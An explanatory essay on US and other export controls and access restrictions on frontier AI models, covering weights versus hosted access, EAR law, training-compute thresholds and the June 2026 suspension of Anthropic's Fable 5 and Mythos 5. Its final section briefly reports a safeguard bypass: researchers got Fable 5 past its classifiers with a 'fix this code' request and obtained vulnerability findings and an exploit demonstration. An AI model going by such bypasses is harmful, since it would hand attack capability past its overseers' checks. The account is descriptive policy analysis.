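# Export controls and access restrictions on frontier AI models, and what they mean for users

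## What exactly is restricted when a government restricts an AI model?

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons, machine tools and encryption, and more recently to the chips used to train AI systems. States are now extending these controls to AI models themselves. The United States did so in June 2026 with an order covering two models from the company Anthropic, and China published a draft export list that October. Other rules keep foreign models out of the home market. How any of these rules affects a particular person depends heavily on whether that person holds the model as a file or uses it as a service that someone else runs.

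### The file and the service

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The finished numbers, known as the model's weights, are stored in ordinary files that anyone who has them can copy.

The files are big but manageable. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) puts its size at about 1,250 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on a hard drive from any electronics shop.

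Running the model is harder than storing it, because the computer has to keep the weights in fast memory, close to the chips that do the arithmetic. Engineers save space by rounding the weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes running a 284-billion-parameter model, mostly in 4-bit form, on a single server with four AMD accelerators and about 512 gigabytes of fast memory in total. The server produced 89 tokens a second for one user (a token is a word or a piece of one) and 1,327 a second in total for 64 users at once. So a university department or a mid-sized firm can run a fairly strong model on its own server, but a laptop can't run this one.

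The developer decides who gets the file containing a model's weights. If anyone can download it, the model is open-weight, as DeepSeek-V3 is. If the developer keeps it, the model is closed-weight and outsiders get hosted access, which means they use an app or website, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), while the model runs on someone else's machines.

An open-weight model can also be hosted. Someone who wants to use DeepSeek-V3 can run it on their own server, rent access to a copy that a cloud company runs, or use DeepSeek's own app. Nobody can remotely switch off the copy on their own server. A cloud company can cut them off, but they can then move to another host that runs the same model. DeepSeek can cut off users of its app, and it also receives whatever they type. Only the developer and the hosts it has picked can supply a closed-weight model,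 so a user they refuse can't get that model elsewhere.

Publication matters so much to regulators because a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. But someone who has downloaded the weights gets no improved version unless the developer publishes one, so a government that acts late can still affect the next model.

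### Export, re-export and deemed export

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian goods and technology with military uses. In its rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), "export" has a broader meaning than in ordinary speech.

In the simplest case, an export is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" (BIS, *§ 734.13 Export*). An engineer in Seattle who copies a weights file to a server in Frankfurt has exported it, just as if she had mailed the hard drive. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export, which is a transfer from one foreign country to another. If a firm in Frankfurt then sends the file to São Paulo, US rules can still apply even though no American took part.

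A deemed export happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code (program text that people can read) to a foreign person who is also in the United States. BIS treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a chip designer in Texas who lets an Indian colleague on a work visa read controlled design files has made a deemed export to India. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status, such as refugees. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a US national laboratory in California, lists reading plans, talking and hands-on training as forms of release.

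Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item can be subject to the rules and still be legal to export without a licence, and most published software isn't subject to them at all. The exclusion of published software is a large obstacle to using export law against open-weight models.

Hosted access fits the definitions least well. When a user in Frankfurt queries a model in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only text crosses the border. It is far from obvious whether this is an export of the model, though the June 2026 order treated it as one.

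### Which way the rule points, and the reasons for it

An outbound restriction stops a domestic model from reaching foreigners. An inbound restriction stops people at home from using or distributing a foreign one. The name of a legal tool doesn't always show which kind of restriction it imposes. In 2026 some US officials suggested putting export controls, among other restrictions, on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Their stated grievance was that Chinese developers had allegedly distilled American models, meaning they had trained their own models on the American models' outputs. Export controls are an outbound tool, but here they would have served partly to discourage Americans from using a foreign product. Other proposals were openly inbound. An essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national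 security, describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models.

Governments give four main reasons for restrictions in either direction:

- Misuse: a capable model could help someone carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.
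- Military use by rivals. In a rule of November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things advanced models could support. (US documents now often write "SI", for super intelligence, where they used to write "AI"; an executive order changed the term.)
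- Data security, mainly the fear that what users type into a Chinese service ends up with the Chinese state.
- Dependence on foreign suppliers, who can withdraw a model or be ordered to. After the June order, Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, a report for the Canadian outlet BetaKit, described shockwaves through the technology sector.

These reasons don't support the same rules. The data argument applies to hosted access, since a copy of DeepSeek-V3 on a server in Ohio with no outside connection sends no data to China. The misuse argument applies mostly to downloaded copies, because a host can refuse requests, keep logs and close accounts, while nobody monitors a private copy. A government worried about both would reduce the data risk but increase the misuse risk by pushing people from the app to the download.

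### Where a rule can act

Several other parties stand between an AI model's developer and its users, and a government can apply its rule to any of them. Users' experience differs a good deal depending on which party the rule applies to.

| Point of control | Who must obey | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | The app or API stops working, for everyone or for some countries or nationalities |
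| Cloud host | The company whose computers run the model | The model disappears from that host's list; an open-weight model may remain on others |
| Download site | The site that stores the weights | The page is gone or asks for proof of location; existing copies still run |
| App store | The store's operator | New installations and updates fail; the installed app and the website may keep working |
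| Importer | The firm that brings in a foreign model, or a product with one inside | The product arrives late, with another model, or never |
| Employer | The firm, university or public body | A blocked website at work, or a question about citizenship |
| User | The individual | Often nothing at all, because the download still works and the risk is legal |
| Chip supplier | The seller of the chips, and sometimes the data centre that buys them | Nothing directly; perhaps slower service, higher prices or fewer new models |

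The developer is the obvious target when a government restricts a closed-weight model. One letter to the company is enough to cut off access within hours. Such an order can also affect far more people than the government named. The June 2026 order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam notes, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

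Orders to hosts, download sites and app stores rely on there being few places to get a model. If a government has an open-weight model removed from one American download site, users can look for a copy on a foreign site or get one from a colleague. The order may still reduce use of the model, because many people will not look elsewhere and a firm with lawyers is likely to drop a model once a well-known host has done so, but people who want the file can still get it.

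Employers have long helped enforce export controls. BIS names universities, research institutions and firms in the biochemical, medical and computer sectors as the typical users of deemed-export licences, so such organisations already have staff who check what foreign colleagues may see. Applying these checks to a general-purpose tool that many employees use all day would be new. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note on the June order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users.

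Chip suppliers are the furthest from the user, and the United States has the most developed rules for them. The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a group of countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the group includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. A cloud host also needs a licence if its data centre starts serving such companies after it has bought the chips. A host that was already serving them has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. In its press release, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from getting round the existing limits on chip shipments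 by renting the same chips in third countries.

The November rule does not restrict any model. A Chinese developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia can still publish the models it has already trained, and anyone can still download them. Any effect would come later and indirectly, because the developer would have less computing power for training models and serving customers. Users would find it very hard to distinguish this effect from an ordinary slowdown.

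### Measuring a model by its training compute

The US and the EU have both used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to decide which models count as "advanced". A US rule of January 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for closed-weight models. BIS chose training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The government never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the threshold still serves as a reference point. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. EU law presumes that a model above 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within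 two weeks and takes on other duties, but may still offer the model.

Outsiders can estimate the figure from two numbers that developers of open-weight models often publish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per token of training text for each parameter in use. Each parameter first takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations.

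"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts: they contain many sub-networks, and only a few of them do any work on a given token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, out of the 671 billion, and 14.8 trillion tokens of training text. So:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about one-thirtieth of 10^26 and also below the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25, which is eighteen times too high and well over the EU's threshold.

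DeepSeek puts the cost of this main training run at $5.3 million in chip rental, excluding earlier research and experiments. At the same price and efficiency, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million.

A sharp threshold can be hard to apply. The published figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, don't establish which side of the EU's threshold it is on. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the model, the larger of two with open weights. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24, or 3% under the threshold. That figure leaves out the further training after the main run, and Epoch AI allows a factor of three either way even for estimates it marks as confident.

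The larger problem is that the same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year. V4-Pro used about a tenth of 10^26, yet DeepSeek puts it only three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. By the same formula, the smaller V4-Flash used about 2.5 × 10^24, less than DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash beats V3.2, a later model in the V3 line, on most benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports performance on a par with V4-Pro from a model with at most 16 billion active parameters. A model of that size would have to train on about 100 trillion tokens to use as much compute as V4-Pro did.

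## Which US laws can stop a model from reaching foreigners?

As of December 2026, no published US regulation lists general-purpose AI models as items that need an export licence. One did from January 2025 until November 2026, but the government never enforced it. The Commerce Department can still order an individual company to get a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, and strict rules apply to the chips that models run on. The legality of the June order depends largely on whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as exporting it. The government's position on that question is weak but not hopeless.

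### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

The EAR rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Unlike earlier export control statutes it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Suppose a US developer wants to send the weights of a closed model to a customer abroad. It has to work through six questions:

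1. Is the item subject to the EAR? Almost everything in the United States is, including software and technical knowledge, and so are US-made items abroad and some foreign-made items that depend on US parts or technology. Unpublished weights on the developer's server are covered.
2. How does BIS classify it? BIS keeps a Commerce Control List on which each entry has a five-character code. In the code 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology (a D would mean software). Anything covered but not listed goes into a residual class called EAR99. General-purpose model weights now normally end up there.
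3. Where is it going? A listed item needs a licence for some countries and not for others. An EAR99 item needs one only for embargoed places such as Cuba or Iran, unless the next two questions catch it.
4. Who will receive it? Organisations on the Entity List, a US blacklist, generally can't receive even EAR99 items without a licence.
5. What will they use it for? Some uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, trigger a licence requirement for any item.
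6. Does an exception apply? The EAR contain a set of standing permissions, for instance for certain government purposes.

So the developer could send its weights to a bank in Frankfurt without a licence, but would need one to send them to a Shanghai company on the Entity List. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications along with BIS.

### Why published weights mostly escape

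Published software and technology are not subject to the EAR, with a few exceptions. Section 734.7 of the regulations treats an item as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website counts. The EAR's other tests therefore don't apply to a published file, so the EAR do not stop a Chinese company on the Entity List from downloading an American open-weight model from a public site. Sanctions law is separate and may still apply.

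This exclusion may not cover a model whose licence forbids redistribution, or whose download page screens applicants, even if people loosely call it open. BIS has also made exceptions to the exclusion. Publishers of some encryption software have to notify the government first, and since 2020 certain files that a machine can use directly to make a gun remain under the EAR even when someone posts them online. BIS could try to make a similar exception for model weights, though it would face a free-speech challenge.

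Export rules stop covering an open-weight model once it is released. Before then, it is an unpublished file on a US server, and BIS could in principle order its developer not to send it abroad without a licence. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one seems to be just before publication.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, suggests that section 734.7 might also have given Anthropic a way out in June. That seems doubtful, because although many people could use Fable 5, nobody outside the company and its partners could obtain the model itself or pass it on.

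### The rule that listed model weights, on paper

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. Its stated purpose was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to foreign buyers who accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created category 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

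Exporting such weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies from close allies. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when foreigners could download a better model for free. The rule's scope would therefore have narrowed automatically as open models, including Chinese ones, improved.

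4E091 covered copies of a model's weights, so it would have affected a developer that wanted to install its model in a foreign data centre, or a foreign engineer with access to the weights. Ordinary users would hardly have noticed it, because it didn't cover using a model through an app, even from abroad.

Good sources give the wrong date for the rule's repeal. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for some security duties, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells on JD Supra. On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay dates the rescission to that announcement, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) says Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. But the announcement did not repeal the rule, and its text stayed in the regulations for another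 eighteen months.

The Diffusion Rule had moved an older chip restriction, on companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, to a different part of the EAR. When BIS stopped enforcing the new rule, exporters couldn't tell whether it had suspended the old restriction as well, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS eventually confirmed that the restriction had applied all along.

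Morrison Foerster confirms that the interim rule of November 19, 2026 formally removed 4E091 and most of the Diffusion Rule. The interim rule kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US controls on foreign-made advanced chips. 4E091 was still in the printed regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June, but to rely on it, Commerce would have had to revive a rule the administration had publicly disowned, and 4E091 would have covered only the weights.

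### The two legal grounds of the June letter

Commerce instead used an is-informed letter, a private notice in which BIS tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and they often precede a public rule. The June 12 letter was far broader, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5.

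Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR as legal grounds in the letter.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the U.S. Code covers emerging technologies essential to national security. At first sight it fits well, because it allows Commerce to impose interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which describes an is-informed letter.

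But this power covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several departments must identify emerging technologies together, through a process that includes a public comment period. Commerce has not pointed to any such process for Anthropic's models. Within a week, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask about the process and on what basis the department could bypass it (Members of Congress, 2026).

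The closest thing to a public answer came in July, when BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review was required, because is-informed letters don't need the sign-off that licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). That may well be true, but Kessler was talking about who reviews licences, and the objection is about how a technology gets onto the list of emerging technologies.

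A better defence would be that the word "interim" implies a power to act quickly, which isn't much use if the government must first finish a slow public process. Commerce could add that BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a long list of possible emerging technologies, including neural networks and deep learning. But asking the public about a whole field falls short of identifying a particular technology, and "interim" also makes sense on the stricter reading, where it would cover the time between identifying a technology and publishing a full rule.

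Two other parts of section 4817 weaken the government's case. In deciding how strict a control should be, Commerce must consider which countries are already under restrictions and who the likely users are. There is little sign that it did so, since the requirement treats a Canadian hospital the same as the Iranian army. The section also bars Commerce from using it to control material protected by section 1702(b) of the same title, which shields "informational materials" from economic sanctions. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says the EAR lack this protection, which is true of most of the EAR but not of controls under section 4817. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the letter on June 23, argues that the models and their outputs are informational materials.

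**Section 744.22(b)** applies to "any item subject to the EAR", so Commerce didn't need to classify the models or put them on any list. But BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the agency to require a licence only where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of certain countries, or in uses that support them. The countries are China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few under embargo or terrorism-related controls. The services BIS gives as examples include Russia's GRU. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption that it will refuse them.

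The government's best argument for extending a rule about the GRU to every foreigner is that access granted to others could be diverted to it. An intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in any country. If users can bypass the model's safeguards and the developer can't tell who its users are, access from Canada carries some of the same risk as access from Moscow. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls the worldwide reach unprecedented.

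This argument seems to have no clear limit. A front company can also buy engineering software, satellite images or a laptop. If the mere possibility of diversion justified a worldwide ban, section 744.22(b) would let BIS cut off foreign sales of almost any useful product, and the section's list of countries would have no effect. The argument is weakest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose identities the company knew. Commerce let those employees use Mythos 5 again two weeks later, in a second letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

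The government could still win in court. Cremean (2026), a law journal article on ECRA and AI, concludes that courts will uphold agencies' decisions on exports. ECRA also exempts most of what Commerce does under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger would therefore have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the letter was poorly reasoned.

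### Is using a hosted model an export?

Both grounds assume there is an export to license. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the June letter covered "sending or taking" the models out of the country and any "release of the model" to a foreign national. But hosted access sends text abroad without sending the model.

Giving a foreigner inside the United States access to a model is a deemed export only if it releases technology or source code to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't enough, because the person must actually learn something about it. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code. The essay also compares this to sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards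 from it to the source code.

Model weights are closer to object code than to source code, because a person can't read them. If they count as software in object-code form, giving the file to a foreign engineer in San Francisco wouldn't be a deemed export. BIS avoided that result in 2025 by listing weights as technology, but it has since deleted the entry. Most commentators, including Rozenshtein, still think the weights are the part of a model that fits export law best.

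BIS considered various kinds of cloud computing in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, it has consistently held that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

There are three ways the government could try to get round them.

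One argument for restricting access is that a foreign lab can train on a model's answers, which is called distillation, and arguably obtain the technology bit by bit. Anthropic has complained that Chinese labs do this. But distillation copies only some of a model's abilities and none of its weights, and it takes far more queries than ordinary users make. At most, it would justify limits on bulk use or on particular customers.

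Another argument treats the model's answers as the export. Rozenshtein points out that the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. If a model writes working instructions for a cyberattack tool, that text might be controlled technology, and the model has clearly released it to the user. The control list already covers certain intrusion software and related technology. In principle, this seems the soundest of the three arguments, but it wouldn't restrict the vast majority of conversations. It also doesn't support Commerce's letter, in which the department named the models but didn't mention particular outputs or identify any controlled item they would help build.

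The third is that the old opinions concerned a different kind of product. Cloud software of 2009 mostly processed the customer's own data and returned the result. A frontier model can supply expertise that the customer never had, and technology controls have always been about the transfer of expertise. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a broader version of this argument as part of the government's case, which is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. On the other side, a comment by the Cato Institute quotes Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who think that rules designed for one-off transfers of fixed information between known parties poorly suit systems that generate endless new output for anonymous users.

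Congress seems to have assumed that BIS lacks this power. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that BIS needs new authority to do what the June letter did. The bill is reasonable but not conclusive evidence of that, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt, judges tend to give little weight to bills that haven't become law, and this bill was aimed mainly at the rental of chips in foreign data centres.

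The objections look stronger than the defence, at least for ordinary hosted use. But the theory can influence developers even if a court would reject it. According to S&P Global, Kessler pointed out at the July hearing that BIS could restrict the spread of a model whose developer stayed out of the government's voluntary review process. A developer facing an overnight shutdown has good reason to cooperate, even if its lawyers doubt this reading of section 744.22(b).

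### Other routes the government could take

Commerce has a power that applies whether or not access counts as an export. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), which created the military-intelligence controls, also restricts what US persons may do to support the same foreign agencies, which can include performing a service. If Anthropic knew that a customer was working for the GRU, this rule would be a much more natural basis for cutting off that customer, but it couldn't justify cutting off everyone else.

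Sanctions law could also restrict a model, and it can reach a service without proof of an export. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and the Treasury already uses it to prohibit some cloud-based services to Russia. But the president must first declare an emergency about a foreign threat, the protection for informational materials applies, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an even weaker basis for the June order. IEEPA would work better against a named company or country than against all foreigners.

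Mayer Brown suggests a published control in the 0Y521 series. This is a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. The Y is a placeholder, so software goes into 0D521 and technology into 0E521. The Defense and State departments must agree to an entry. It lasts a year, and BIS can extend it twice.

BIS used the category for AI in January 2020, when it put software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images into 0D521, with a licence requirement for every country except Canada. A similar entry for frontier models could set out which capabilities or test results subject a model to export controls, and it would apply to every developer. That would answer the complaint that Commerce singled out Anthropic while leaving comparable models alone. But it wouldn't make querying a hosted model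 an export or cover weights already published.

### Controlling the chips instead

For a while the government has had more success regulating hardware, where its authority under export law is clear. The November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips continues this approach. The licence requirement applies to the chip itself, which is shipped across a border, so the government doesn't have to decide whether renting a chip over the internet is an export. If a foreign data centre later takes on large Chinese customers, the rule treats the change in use as a new transfer of the chips.

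The requirement applies once a data centre provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to Chinese or other covered companies. The measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 of them:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

DeepSeek-V3's main training run took about 2.7 million chip-hours on a close relative of the H100. A cluster just below the threshold could repeat that run in about five months, but at the same efficiency it would need more than twelve years for a run of 10^26 operations. The rule allows small and medium-sized projects but would make it very hard to train a frontier model on rented chips without a licence. Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several sites because, according to Morrison Foerster,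 data centres networked to work as a unit count together.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media use to choose what to show people. It also adds a general licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. US-headquartered companies can avoid that requirement if the exporter files reports. BIS says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export regulation. The rule is in force, but BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027 and could still change it.

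The chip rule may also affect some hosted models. BIS says it wants to limit computing power for running advanced models as well as for training them. A cloud company in Malaysia could plausibly cross the threshold if it served a model from any country to Chinese corporate customers on a very large scale, but a few employees using a chatbot would not be enough.

BIS has removed model weights from its control list, but it still controls some of them directly through conditions on chip export licences. Since January 2026, it has been willing to consider licences for some advanced chips going to China, case by case. If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the applicant must verify that weights trained on them won't go to users not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Taken literally, this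 condition would stop someone who rents the chips from publishing an open-weight model trained on them.

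## What happened when the United States cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched the two models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep them from every foreign national. Anthropic shut both off for all customers that night, and the public didn't get Fable 5 back until July 1. The US government had never before used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

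### Three days on the market

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In April, Anthropic gave a few partners an earlier Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing. That model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps defenders repair their systems and attackers break into them. On June 9, Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to everyone.

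Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block what looks like harmful hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so someone who got slightly past the filter would usually reach only harmless material.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours helping Anthropic attack these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a bypass that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company had warned that people would probably find narrower ones.

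The government's official policy at the time was cooperation. On June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Just Security points out that the president could not have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order didn't invoke one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce invoked the export control statute.

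### The letter and the shutdown

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Until further notice, the company needed an individual licence to transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

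The order didn't cover US citizens or permanent residents, so Anthropic could have kept serving them, but it couldn't reliably identify them. A billing address in Ohio doesn't show whether a customer is a citizen or a visiting student, whom the order did cover. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so checking everyone's status would have been a huge project. It switched off both models for everyone and left its other models running.

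### What set it off

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the technique was little more than asking the model to read some code and fix what was wrong with it.

The government's public explanations are brief. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the order, an administration official said that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. Anthropic says the bypass concerned Fable. The difference matters because Anthropic had already given Glasswing partners access to most of Mythos' hacking abilities, while a serious bypass of Fable could have given that access to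 anyone with an account.

At the July House hearing, members asked BIS head Kessler about a *Wall Street Journal* report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it. According to S&P Global, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done the evaluation itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

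Officials had also tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, Axios reports, and sent the letter when the company refused. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said the export controls came two hours after the refusal. His account and Kessler's are compatible if officials assessed the risk first and then asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Even so, the letter seems to have been used to enforce a request that Anthropic was supposedly free to decline.

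Anthropic's main defence is its finding that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Kimi is the strongest example because foreign attackers can download it, and a letter to a US company cannot remove their access. If Anthropic is right, the shutdown did not keep this particular ability from anyone.

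Anthropic had an interest in this result, and the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same bypass might have produced something worse on a harder target. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed no hacking ability specific to Mythos. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has reported CAISI's opinion accurately, it's hard to see what in CAISI's work would have justified the order.

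Outside commentators have mostly discussed the process, and few have assessed the bypass. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts global safety and governance. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. On the public evidence, the bypass looks minor and withdrawing the whole model seems disproportionate, so the government's case would have to rest on findings it has not published.

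### The less protected model came back first

| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Anyone | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | About 100 approved US companies and federal agencies |
| From July 1 | Anyone, with a stricter filter | The approved US organisations, with more to follow |

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. This was two weeks after the first letter, not one week as Mayer Brown states. Quartz (2026) reported that roughly 100 companies and agencies were cleared. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

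Export licensing depends on knowing who receives an item, which helps explain why the version with fewer safeguards returned first. Officials can review a hundred organisations by name, but not the general public. Lutnick kept the power to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios.

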